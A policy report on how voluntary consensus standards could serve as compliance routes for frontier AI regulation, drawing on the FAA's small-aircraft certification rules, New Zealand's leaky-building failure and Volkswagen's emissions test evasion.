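# Voluntary consensus standards as compliance routes for frontier AI regulation

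## Performance-based rules, consensus standards and how law connects them

A voluntary consensus standard is a technical document that manufacturers, users and other interested parties agree on through a standards body, such as ASTM International or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Following one is optional unless a law or contract requires it. Governments use these standards because many safety laws state only the result a firm must achieve, leaving open how the firm can show that it has achieved it. American regulators certify small aircraft this way, and European product law rests on a similar principle. This approach is now a candidate for regulating frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

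### Three ways to write a rule

Take fire safety in an office building. A regulator who wants everyone to get out alive can write the requirement in at least three ways (the figures are only illustrative):

- Prescriptive: every floor must have two staircases, each at least 1.2 metres wide.
- Performance-based: all occupants must be able to leave the building within four minutes.
- Management-based: the owner must study how a fire could trap people, write an evacuation plan, train the staff in it and revise it every year.

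An inspector can check the staircases with a tape measure, and a builder knows before construction starts whether the design is legal. But the regulator has to know in advance what makes a building safe, and an architect who finds a better layout with one staircase cannot use it. The four-minute rule leaves the layout to the architect, but the inspector must find out whether the particular building meets the limit. If the measurement is poor, an unsafe building can pass.

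Management rules suit hazards that differ from site to site and results that are hard to measure. Coglianese and Lazer named this type of rule in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Using cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, they described it as a duty to plan towards a public goal, with freedom over how to reach it. Its weakness is that an owner can file an excellent plan and change nothing.

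The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a study of high-hazard industries, classifies rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to the problem or the whole problem. It also includes a further type, the general duty, such as American employers' duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure.

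In practice people use the labels loosely. The National Academies warn that some professionals call a rule "performance-based" when it is really a duty to run a management programme. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on frontier AI, notes that the term has also been used to mean principle-based regulation, and offers the sample principle that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Unlike the four-minute requirement, this principle names a result but no measurable quantity, so two honest assessors could disagree indefinitely about whether the same model meets it.

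Even the four-minute rule is incomplete. It does not specify whether the clock starts at the first smoke or at the alarm, how many of the occupants use wheelchairs, or whether the owner may run a computer simulation instead of a drill. A statute that covered all of this would be very long and soon out of date, so legislators tend to leave these details to a standard.

### What makes it a consensus standard

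The usual American definition comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB's *Circular No. A-119, Revised*, in force in its present form since January 2016, lists five attributes of the process. Openness means that interested parties have a meaningful opportunity to take part, without discrimination, and can see how the process works. Balance means that many different kinds of participant are meaningfully involved and none of them controls the outcome. Due process requires public procedures, adequate notice of meetings, enough time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections, and an impartial way to resolve conflicts. There must also be an appeals process for procedural complaints. Consensus is general agreement, "but not necessarily unanimity", after fair consideration of objections.

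All five requirements concern only how a committee writes a standard, so it can meet them all and still produce a weak one. The definition requires appeals only on procedure, so a member who thinks the standard is unsafe may have no way to appeal.

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* wrote existing White House policy on consensus standards into law. Section 12(d) requires federal agencies to use technical standards from consensus bodies to carry out their policies, and to help draft those standards when doing so serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency may decline to use a standard that conflicts with other law or is "otherwise impractical", but its head must explain the choice to OMB. OMB interprets "impractical" broadly, to include standards that would be inadequate, ineffectual or less useful than another.

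Federal agencies seldom report using their own standards in place of consensus ones. The *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) counts 83 such government-written standards in use, two of them new in the 2024 fiscal year. The count understates how often government writes its own standards, because it leaves out the Defense Department and NASA, and agencies need not report cases where no similar consensus standard exists. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, wrote bunk bed rules that go beyond an ASTM standard because it wanted more protection for children against entrapment. For button-battery packaging labels, it reviewed fourteen existing standards and found that none alone met the statute's requirements.

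The Commission could do this because the circular requires agencies to use standards but still lets them decide how much risk is acceptable and what level of protection the public gets. OMB (2016), in its notice on the revision, also kept agencies free to choose private standards from outside the consensus process, as many commenters had wanted for emerging technologies. That freedom could matter a good deal in AI. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and found that industry consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and government AI safety institutes already publish guidance and benchmarks that often function much like formal standards.

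### Test methods, performance levels and management processes

Standards differ in what they specify, so legislators should check which kind they are adopting. For the office building, a test-method standard would specify how to run the evacuation drill, including how many people take part, whether they know about it beforehand and when the clock starts. A performance standard would set the four-minute limit. A management standard would describe how the owner maintains the evacuation plan from year to year, with training and audits.

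Test methods are the least contentious kind of standard. OMB tells agencies that mainly empirical measurement and testing standards will ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. But a test method only yields a number, and someone still has to choose the acceptance threshold, the result at which a building or an AI model counts as safe enough.

NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, applies the point to AI. If a standard provides ways to measure risk but sets no limit on it, the public cannot assume that a compliant firm has managed the risk acceptably. Standards bodies hesitate to set such limits because doing so is a policy choice. For example, a committee of engineers can measure how much a system's accuracy differs between racial groups, but it has no special authority to decide how large a difference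 makes the system biased.

Management standards are further still from the product, and a well-run company can meet one and still release a dangerous model. ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how an organisation should manage its AI work. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed named it as one of the few international AI standards that companies have begun to use. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) stresses that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not amount to compliance with the EU AI Act, because the standard deals with the organisation and gives no technical specification for an individual system.

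A standard that supports a performance-based law may itself be quite prescriptive, specifying many materials and dimensions. OMB asks agencies to prefer standards that state required results and, where a document mixes the two approaches, to choose whichever gives firms more flexibility.

### How law refers to a standard

Once a suitable standard exists, a legislature has to decide how much weight to give it. The options range from requiring only discussion of standards to requiring compliance with them.

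Disclosure is the lightest way for law to connect to standards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to publish whether, and to what extent, they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey of American state law for the Future of Privacy Forum. Developers remain free to choose among standards, and the regulator gets information but has no say in whether the chosen standard is a good one.

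A standard can also matter in court without a statute. In a negligence case the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and industry standards are evidence of what reasonable firms do. One South Carolina court called such evidence "often highly probative". A firm that followed the standard can therefore show a jury objective evidence of care, and a plaintiff can presumably use the same standard against a firm that ignored it. But compliance is only evidence, and Fryc lists cases in which it did not protect manufacturers from punitive damages, including one where the company knew of a remaining risk and failed to warn of it. The regulator gives up the initiative under this approach, because a court decides what was reasonable, one case at a time and usually after somebody has been hurt.

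A legal defence gives the firm more certainty. Texas offers an affirmative defence to developers and deployers that comply with the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or with another recognised framework. The defendant has to prove this defence, but one that does so escapes liability even where the state has proved its allegations. A company can prepare for that years in advance by keeping good records. The state, however, gives up its power to punish some real violations. The NIST document is a framework for managing risk and sets no level of safety that a model must reach.

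The next step up is to accept a standard as a means of compliance. American agencies sometimes treat a standard as an acceptable but not compulsory way to meet a regulation, according to *U.S. Standards System* by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards in the United States. The European version is the presumption of conformity, under which a firm that follows an officially cited standard counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that the firm still has a duty to comply with the law, but the burden of evidence shifts. Firms may take another route, but then they have to show for themselves that they meet the requirements.

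Such a presumption protects a firm much more than guidance does. ANSI also describes agencies that use standards as advisory guidelines, where a company can follow every clause and the agency may still find a violation. Under a presumption, the authority has to show why following the standard was not enough. In practice, the committee's view of what is safe enough becomes the default, and a regulator who disagrees needs the expertise and staff to prove the committee wrong.

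When a regulation makes a standard mandatory, firms have no other way to comply. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration did this when it incorporated the National Electrical Code into its regulations by reference, giving a voluntary document the force of law. *Strength of reference*, from the Croatian standards institute (HZN), calls this an exclusive reference, as opposed to an indicative reference, which makes the standard one of several ways to comply. Firms gain certainty and know that their competitors face the same demands, but they lose the freedom over method that made a performance-based rule attractive. The regulator gets a text it can enforce, but someone else wrote it, and the regulation may keep referring to an old edition until the agency amends it. OMB asks agencies to review such references every three to five years. Readers may also have to pay to see what the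 law requires. NTIA calculated that the ISO and IEEE standards cited in comments it received on AI accountability would cost more than $1,700 in total.

The quality of the standard matters more with each of these steps. A standard with no real substance does little damage under a disclosure law, because critics can read the disclosure and complain. But it shields whoever follows it if the law treats following the standard as grounds for presuming compliance.

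### Frontier models and their evaluation

Laws often identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. One such threshold is more than 10^26 operations. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the AI Act itself sets the number above which a general-purpose model counts as having high-impact capabilities, rather than leaving it to a standards committee. Compute is a convenient trigger for legal duties because it is easy to count, but it is at best a rough guide to what a model can do.

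Developers and regulators need model evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, to inform decisions about risk. Testers might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it stops when its user tells it to. The results depend partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into the prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts that can raise a model's score. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough. Developers describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risks in their own documents, called frontier AI frameworks.

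In the office building example, the law can specify four minutes and a standard can describe the drill. For a frontier model, a standard would have to describe a test for abilities that the previous generation of models may not have had, and someone would have to decide what score is too high. NTIA found in 2024 that the shortage of consensus standards for evaluating AI systems was already a barrier to assurance, perhaps most of all for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on.

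The first of three questions is whether evaluation can be standardised at all, so that two competent laboratories testing the same model would reach the same verdict, and that verdict would be evidence about the model's safety.

An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, which may be too slow for frontier AI. Roberts and Ziosi concluded that the traditional standards bodies should keep to well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" technical specifications to newer, more agile institutions. They caution that their case study, on bias in language models, may not generalise, but dangerous capabilities do not look easier to standardise.

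It may be difficult to keep the standards independent of the developers. Few people know how to audit the most advanced models, and the developers are an obvious source of that knowledge. A committee may not know enough to write a useful test without them, but if it depends on them, it will find it hard to keep any single interest from dominating.

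## How a regulator accepts a consensus standard: small aircraft in the United States

The US rules for small aircraft are a clear working example of a regulator accepting consensus standards as a means of compliance. They are in Part 23 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) airworthiness regulations, which covers aeroplanes that seat up to 19 passengers and weigh up to 19,000 pounds (about 8.6 tonnes) at take-off.

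### From design rules to stated results

Until 2017, Part 23 prescribed much of an aeroplane's design and sorted aeroplanes by weight and engine type. This worked while light aeroplanes were also simple. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) explains that it stopped working when manufacturers began to build light aeroplanes with high performance. The agency responded with stricter rules, often based on those for larger transport aeroplanes, and makers of slow, simple aeroplanes had to meet some of them too.

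When a prescriptive rule did not fit a new design, the FAA had to write a special condition, grant an exemption or find that the design was equally safe, all of which took time. An advisory committee of manufacturers, trade associations and foreign aviation authorities reported a prevailing view in the industry that the only way to reduce the business risk of a new aeroplane was to avoid novel designs. The committee also considered prescriptive rules a major barrier to fitting safety improvements to existing aeroplanes.

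Congress passed the Small Airplane Revitalization Act in November 2013. The Act required the FAA to replace prescriptive rules with performance-based ones, and to use consensus standards to clarify how particular designs could meet the safety objectives. A joint study by the FAA and industry, begun in 2008, had already recommended putting general requirements in the regulation and the detail in industry standards.

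The FAA published the new Part 23 in December 2016 but delayed the effective date to 30 August 2017, partly to allow time to train its own engineers and the industry's. The rewrite removed most of the old rules' text but kept their level of safety as the benchmark, except for icing and loss of control, where the FAA raised it.

### The rule, the committee and the notice

Section 23.2010, the FAA's *Accepted means of compliance* (2016), requires an applicant to use a means of compliance that the head of the FAA has accepted, which may include consensus standards. Anyone who wants acceptance for another means must submit it in a form the agency finds acceptable. A manufacturer therefore does not have to follow any consensus standard, but it must use a method the FAA has accepted and cannot simply argue afterwards that its aeroplane is safe.

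Most of the standards come from ASTM International's committee F44 on general aviation aircraft. FAA staff work there with manufacturers and other interested parties, and members vote on each draft. F44 writes separate standards on subjects such as structures, fuel storage and flight controls. An umbrella document, F3264, lists which standards apply to each section of Part 23. According to its current edition, ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Normal Category Aeroplanes Certification* (2025), F3264 includes only standards that the committee considers mature enough for general use in certification.

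The FAA reviews each edition and publishes a notice naming the exact revisions it accepts, such as F3264-17, the 2017 edition of F3264. The first such notice, *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018), extends acceptance to later versions in which ASTM only corrects editorial errors or reapproves the text without technical changes, as it may do in the review it requires every five years. A technical revision needs a new acceptance, so the ASTM committee cannot change what counts as compliance on its own.

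The FAA also invited public comments in the 2018 notice, but it accepted the standards without waiting for them. It promised to consider the comments when it next reviewed the standards. The FAA describes a more recent notice, *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), as guidance that is not legally binding in its own right. The binding duty to use some accepted means comes from section 23.2010.

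### One requirement, from the rule to the flight test

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The aeroplane may then drop or roll, and near the ground the pilot may not have enough height to recover. Section 23.2150 of Part 23, which covers stalls and spins, requires among other things that a single-engine aeroplane not certified for aerobatics have no tendency to depart inadvertently from controlled flight. That requirement states an aim, but a test pilot also needs to know which manoeuvres to fly and what to measure.

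The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), a list effective from 18 November 2026, connects section 23.2150 to section 5.11 of F3264-25. That section points to F3180/F3180M-25, the ASTM standard on low-speed flight. With the FAA's changes, the standard contains limits such as these:

- In a stall below 25,000 feet, the pilot must be able to prevent more than 20 degrees of roll or heading change by normal use of the controls.
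- In a stall during a turn, the aeroplane must not bank beyond 60 degrees in the direction of the turn, or roll past wings-level the other way.

The FAA's text also sets the conditions of the test. For stalls with power on, a turbine engine must deliver at least the maximum thrust it can sustain continuously. If this would raise the nose more than 30 degrees before the stall, the pilot may reduce power, but the nose must stay more than 25 degrees up until the aeroplane stalls. Without these conditions, an applicant could presumably choose a gentler power setting and get a better result. The test still requires some judgement, because an aeroplane that rolls past wings-level may pass if the test pilot finds its roll control adequate.

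The applicant then has to produce evidence of compliance. An FAA advisory circular (2017) distinguishes a means of compliance, a detailed design standard, from a method of compliance, the way an applicant shows that its aeroplane meets that standard. Methods include flight tests, ground tests, analysis and similarity. The applicant lists its chosen means in a certification plan or compliance checklist, and should describe the method in enough detail for the FAA to tell whether the method will produce all the necessary data.

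A firm developing a conventional four-seat aeroplane would list F3180/F3180M-25, with the FAA's changes, as its means of complying with section 23.2150, and would probably name flight tests as the method. Its pilots would fly the stalls, and the firm would submit the recorded roll, heading and bank angles. Because the FAA has already accepted the standard, the firm and the agency would not need to debate whether 20 degrees is the right limit. The agency would still have to decide whether the standard suits this aeroplane and whether the aeroplane stays within that limit.

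### What the FAA changes

In 2018 the FAA accepted 63 means of compliance based on 30 standards. It accepted 46 as published and added its own changes to the other 17. The November 2026 list covers 50 standards. The FAA accepts 32 of them without specific changes and 16 with changes, and declines to accept two, both on electric propulsion, for general use.

Some edits turn advice into a requirement. F2490-20 is an ASTM guide to analysing whether an aircraft's power sources can supply its electrical equipment. The 2026 list replaces "should" with "must" throughout, so that an applicant using the guide cannot skip the steps it only recommends. The same entry removes an assumption that night is the worst case for the electrical load and ties the worst case to the aircraft's safety assessment. The FAA, though an expert regulator, took more than four years to make these corrections. It had accepted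 this edition without changes in its third notice, *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2022), and again in 2025.

Other edits put numbers on acceptance thresholds that the committee had expressed in words. F3254, on how an aircraft's systems interact with its structure, used the terms "remote" and "extremely improbable" in its figures. In its second notice, *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2020), the FAA replaced "remote" with a probability of 10^-5, or one in 100,000, and "extremely improbable" with 10^-8 for most small aeroplanes and 10^-9 for those in Level 4, the top certification level. The substitutions remain in the 2026 list. This fits NTIA's point that setting such limits is a policy choice.

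The FAA does not always require more than the committee. In 2020 it halved one of the radio field strengths that aircraft systems had to withstand, from 100 to 50 volts per metre. In the current stall standard, it decided that spin resistance need not depend on a points system or additional safety features. But it deleted a section on descent arrest systems because it does not count them towards compliance with the stall rule.

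Several ASTM documents contain tables showing which requirements apply to which type of aircraft. The FAA rejected these tables in 2020 after finding errors, and it still rejects many of them, so its own staff decide which requirements apply. The FAA made its most extensive changes, about ten pages of them, to a 2024 standard on rechargeable lithium batteries. One change requires that the FAA receive a video of the thermal runaway test, in which battery cells overheat uncontrollably.

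The ASTM committee, F44, can adopt the FAA's corrections to a standard. In 2022 the FAA added a rule that pilots of Level 4 aeroplanes must still have a usable view after losing vision through any one windshield panel. It also let applicants use the corresponding section from a newer ASTM edition, and the 2026 list accepts the latest edition of that standard without changes. FAA staff take part in F44, so a change the FAA makes in one notice can become a proposal for the standard's next revision.

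### How long acceptance takes

The table shows six acceptances of F3264, including those in the 2025 notice and in the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2024). An ASTM designation gives only the year of an edition, so the delay for the first five acceptances can only be calculated as a range.

| Edition | FAA acceptance effective | Time since the ASTM edition |
|---|---|---|
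| F3264-17 | 11 May 2018 | 4 to 16 months |
| F3264-19 | 22 September 2020 | 9 to 21 months |
| F3264-21 | 11 March 2022 | 2 to 14 months |
| F3264-23 | 29 May 2024 | 5 to 17 months |
| F3264-24 | 20 May 2025 | 5 to 17 months |
| F3264-25 | 18 November 2026 | about 12 months |

The last figure is based on ASTM International's page for F3264-25, which lists its last update as 12 November 2025. A typical delay therefore seems to be around a year, on top of the time the committee needs to write the revision.

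The FAA takes much longer to accept contested material. F44 revised its stall standard in 2019, but in 2020 the FAA kept the 2016 edition. In 2022 it declined general acceptance of the 2019 text "due to inexperience" with one of its alternatives. The FAA was still relying on the 2016 edition in May 2025 and did not accept a newer one until November 2026, when it left out a part on preventing loss of control in light aircraft. It also cited inexperience in 2022 when it declined the 2019 standard on electric propulsion, and the 2022 revision of that standard still lacks general acceptance.

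Manufacturers can work around the delay because the notices let applicants request case-by-case acceptance of a revision that the FAA has not yet accepted. The delay also does limited harm when the product changes slowly. For example, a 2016 method for testing stalls still works on a conventional aeroplane designed in 2026.

### Designs that the standards do not cover

According to the 2026 list, its means of compliance are for traditional Part 23 aeroplanes and "not for novel designs". Earlier notices give unmanned aeroplanes and vertical take-off aircraft as examples of such designs. Makers of these aircraft may have to propose their own means of compliance.

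Under the FAA's 2017 circular, an applicant proposing an alternative to an accepted means of compliance identifies where it departs from that means and explains why the alternative meets the intent of the rule. The FAA office responsible for the project considers, among other things, the safety risk, the applicant's technical ability and how controversial the method is. It then handles the request through an "issue paper", a formal record of a certification question and its resolution. The FAA advises applicants to allow extra time for this, and describes accepted consensus standards as the fastest path.

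The agency does not share an applicant's proposal with third parties without permission, although it suggests that the applicant offer the proposal to a standards body. A second firm with a similar design may therefore have to make the whole case from scratch. The committee learns from the first project only if the firm that paid for the work chooses to share it.

The FAA can also use its old rules to judge proposed methods of compliance and to fill gaps in accepted standards. For electric propulsion, it required in 2022 that any proposed method establish a level of safety equivalent to that of certified piston and turbine engines. For ordinary aircraft, the accepted standards in 2018 did not cover a runaway of a powered trim system, in which the motor that adjusts the balance of the controls keeps running. The FAA told applicants they could use the old prescriptive paragraph on the subject.

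Congress wanted the reform to encourage innovation, yet the accepted standards are most useful to firms that build familiar aeroplanes. Under a performance-based rule, a firm with a novel design no longer needs an exemption from a design requirement that makes no sense for its aircraft, but it still has to agree with the FAA, project by project, on what would count as proof of compliance.

### Effects on cost, innovation and safety

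The published figures on costs and benefits are forecasts. In 2016 the FAA estimated that the new Part 23 would cost $3.9 million and bring benefits of $27.8 million, with $17.9 million from safety and $9.9 million from cost savings, all in 2015 dollars. The total benefit was $11.0 million at a discount rate of 7 per cent. The FAA also expected to write fewer special conditions and exemptions for modified aircraft.

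The acceptance notices list the standards the FAA accepted but do not show whether any of this happened. They do not record how many aeroplanes manufacturers have certified with those standards, what certification cost, or how the aeroplanes have performed in service. An effect on safety would be hard to isolate because the same reform also raised the requirements for stalls, so a fall in stall accidents could come entirely from the stricter requirements rather than the use of consensus standards. New designs also replace old aircraft slowly. The president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association praised the rewrite in the association's *Part 23 reform FAA releases final rule on small aircraft certification*, but added that the existing fleet needed modernising too.

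The FAA has relied on consensus standards for longer with light-sport aircraft, a class of small recreational aircraft it created in 2004. Their makers follow standards from another ASTM committee, F37, instead of going through full type certification, in which the FAA approves a design in detail. In July 2025 the FAA published a rule known as MOSAIC that opened this route to larger and more capable aircraft from 24 July 2026. Australian Flying's *FAA Administrator accepts MOSAIC standards* (2026) reported that the agency's acceptance of the new standards took effect on 16 July, eight days before the route opened to those aircraft.

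MOSAIC shows that a committee and a regulator can meet a fixed deadline when a law depends on it. The FAA was also willing to expand the arrangement, which suggests that it was satisfied with the earlier results, though this is indirect evidence of safety. A regulator can also tolerate more uncertainty about a recreational aircraft with a few people on board than about a product whose failure could harm thousands.

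### The conditions that made it work

F44 had decades of prescriptive aircraft safety rules to translate into standards, and the FAA still accepts those rules as one means of compliance where they apply. Both F44 and the FAA could compare a new standard with a text that had been in use for years. Frontier AI has no comparable body of detailed rules, only a few years of developers' own frameworks and early guidance.

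The committee could also write its requirements in physical quantities. Two competent test crews can measure 20 degrees of roll and get nearly the same answer, and that number directly measures the behaviour the rule is meant to prevent. The relation between a frontier model's evaluation score and real-world harm is much less certain.

The FAA used accident data to decide where to be strict. It defends its changes to the stall standard in the 2026 list on the ground that most loss-of-control accidents in Part 23 aeroplanes happen at low altitude. Regulators of frontier AI have reports of incidents but no record of the catastrophes they most want to prevent, so they cannot set limits from experience in the same way.

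Finally, the FAA had engineers who could find the errors in a committee's tables and the authority to refuse a standard for years. Refusal also caused little disruption, because manufacturers could keep using the older edition during the dispute. Government institutes have some of the expertise needed for frontier AI, but no American agency yet has the FAA's power to reject both the standard and the product.

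## Two failures of performance-based regulation: leaky buildings and diesel emissions tests

New Zealand rewrote its building rules on the same principle in the early 1990s, but without a regulator that had the FAA's expertise and final say. Tens of thousands of homes leaked, and many of their timber frames rotted. American emissions rules for diesel cars had a numerical limit and a compulsory test, which New Zealand's rules on leaks lacked, but Volkswagen still evaded them for years.

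### New Zealand's building code

*Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) describes an old system in which 19 government departments administered building provisions under more than 30 Acts, while councils had their own differing bylaws. The Building Act 1991 replaced this system with a single performance-based national code, in force from January 1993. The economist Brent Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the main purpose was to increase innovation and efficiency in construction.

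Clause E2 of the code required roofs and outside walls to "prevent the penetration of water that could cause undue dampness" or damage to parts of the building. The clause did not define "undue" or set a measurable limit.

The new national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, published "acceptable solutions", detailed instructions for meeting the code, and "verification methods", such as tests. Councils had to accept a design that followed either, so these documents worked much like the means of compliance that the FAA accepts for small aircraft. An owner who wanted to build differently could propose an "alternative solution". The FAA judges such proposals itself, but in New Zealand a local council or private certifier judged them and had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the design would meet the code.

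The reform let owners hire a private certifier approved by the Authority instead of using the council, and councils had to accept the certifier's certificates. The Act did not require anyone to inspect a building during construction.

### How untested cladding passed

From the mid-1990s many buyers wanted Mediterranean-style houses with flat plastered walls, balconies and no eaves. Builders fixed sheets of fibre cement or plaster-coated polystyrene over a timber frame, often without a drainage gap behind them. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. Rain got in at the joints and could not get out. Hunn and colleagues saw houses in which substantial parts of the frame had rotted within two years of construction.

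The verification method for clause E2 named a test, the joint Australian and New Zealand standard AS/NZS 4284, for checking whether windows, doors and cladding kept water out. The Authority could also approve a product under an official accreditation scheme, and councils then had to accept it. By 2002 the Authority had granted 11 accreditations, none for cladding. Manufacturers complained that the scheme was slow and expensive, and they had little reason to use it because councils and certifiers would accept something easier.

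They accepted an appraisal, a technical opinion from an outside body, usually the Building Research Association of New Zealand (BRANZ). BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific rain penetration tests supporting these appraisals. The appraisals they reviewed did not mention AS/NZS 4284. Recent certificates stated only that a product would "meet, or contribute to meeting" the code if designers, builders and owners used it as the certificate specified. The inquiry considered that this condition cancelled any assurance the certificate might have given.

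Councils and certifiers rarely looked beyond an appraisal, because they lacked the resources and their lawyers told them that it should count as reasonable grounds. Some councils judged their staff by how many consents they issued and how fast. Few inspectors checked the walls before the cladding went on, and several people told the inquiry that inspection fees at the market rate would not cover this check. Clause E2 was also vaguely worded, while the documents on structural strength had detailed criteria, so checkers put their effort into structure rather than leaks.

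More testing of the panels alone might not have helped much. Hunn and colleagues traced the leaks to how builders put the parts together, especially to missing or badly fitted flashings, the strips that keep water out around windows and joints. An appraisal usually covered a single product, but the whole wall had to stay dry. The official recipe also contributed to the leaks, because it accepted sealants as a way to weatherproof joints and builders then relied on them too heavily.

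News of the problem also spread slowly because the rot was inside the walls, owners worried about the value of their homes, and many lawsuits ended in confidential settlements. Vancouver had stopped most construction with one similar type of cladding in January 1996, and North Carolina effectively ended the use of its undrained form two months later. New Zealand's Authority did not appoint its inquiry until February 2002. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes part of the failure to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code.

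### The cost and who was accountable

Hunn and colleagues guessed in 2002 that repairs to apartments built over a decade might cost NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers put the cost for all homes built since 1992 at NZ$11.3 billion, assuming 42,000 failures within a possible range of 22,000 to 89,000. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) cites NZ$23 billion for the top of that range.

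Layton notes that NZ$11.3 billion is the cost of repairs, not the net cost of the reform. Converting the figure to 1991 prices halves it, and discounting future repairs at 8 per cent a year reduces it further to NZ$1.9 billion. Other adjustments, including one for leaks that would have happened under the old rules, bring it to NZ$1.43 billion, excluding harm to health. On these figures, the reform would have paid for itself if it had raised building productivity by about 1.8 per cent. But Layton discounts the repairs and not the value of the buildings. Treating both the same way would raise the break-even gain to roughly 3.5 per cent, which is harder to achieve but not absurd.

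In the best-known analysis of the affair, *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004), the political scientist Peter J. May treats it as a failure of accountability. The reform let builders choose their methods, but the people responsible for holding them to the result could not judge whether unfamiliar cladding would work, and the Authority gave them little guidance. Developers could build where the council was lenient, or use a private certifier instead. May describes the outcome as a "race to the bottom" in approval standards, especially for alternative designs. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, adds that such accountability gaps make subtle forms of regulatory capture possible.

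Accountability after the failures was no better. A developer could liquidate its company once the homes were sold. Insurers stopped covering certifiers, which put many of them out of business. Councils often ended up paying because they were the only defendants left with money. Mondaq's *The BIA and leaky buildings* (2012) reports that one council sued the Authority for approving its inspection processes in 1995, but a divided Supreme Court ruled against the council.

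May and the inquiry differ on how much to blame the councils and private certifiers who checked the buildings. The inquiry, by Hunn and colleagues, did not consider them a fundamental cause and found little difference in performance between the two. That is some evidence against blaming the profit motive alone, because council inspectors with heavy workloads and no usable criteria approved the same kinds of walls.

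In 2004 the government replaced the Act but kept the performance-based approach. Anyone who approves buildings now needs accreditation and registration. Private firms may apply, but when Layton wrote, all 69 registered bodies were councils. The thesis *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the new system as more conservative. But BRANZ (2020) reported that several recent studies had still found leaks in houses less than ten years old.

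### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

The requirement for diesel cars was clear. American rules limited the nitrogen oxides (NOx) in a car's exhaust to a set amount per mile, and the manufacturer had to show in a laboratory that the car met the limit. Technicians put the car on a dynamometer, which works like a large treadmill, and drove it through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measured the exhaust.

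A fixed schedule lets a regulator compare cars fairly, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. For example, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still, and the speed follows a published pattern. Volkswagen's software used such clues to detect the test. It ran the emission controls fully in the laboratory and cut them back on the road. *Real-World versus Type-Approval NOX and CO2 Emissions from Diesel Cars in Europe* (2017), from the research organisation International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), counts 590,000 vehicles in the United States with this illegal "defeat device".

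The evidence against Volkswagen came from outside the approval system. The ICCT hired researchers at West Virginia University to test European-made diesels on American roads. According to slides from West Virginia University (2019), the university had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, and luck played "a major role". Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 and drove them over set routes with varied conditions. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). California's air regulator then took up the investigation.

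Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory do not prove cheating. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a trip average three or four times the laboratory result would not be surprising. He also noted that the United States still had no standard for the emissions of light vehicles in use. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars* (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder), which covers later tests of other makes, found that Jeeps emitted 4 to 8 times the limit in urban and rural driving, and Ram pickups up to about 25 times the limit on the highway. Regulators can use road tests to choose which vehicles to investigate, but someone still has to find out why the results differ.

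### How firms exploit a known test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had dealt with a similar case in 1998, when it sued the leading makers of heavy diesel truck engines. They agreed to pay $83 million, according to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. The laboratory test for those engines averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* explains. The engines passed the test, but on the road their computers allegedly changed the fuel settings to improve responsiveness and fuel economy, which raised emissions above the limit.

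In *The Law of the Test*, a detailed study of the truck case, Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash (2017) argue that the case exposes a weakness in performance-based regulation itself. Regulators leave the method open so that firms will find cheaper ways to reach the goal. But a firm has to pass the test to sell its product, and it can use the same freedom to find cheaper ways to pass the test instead.

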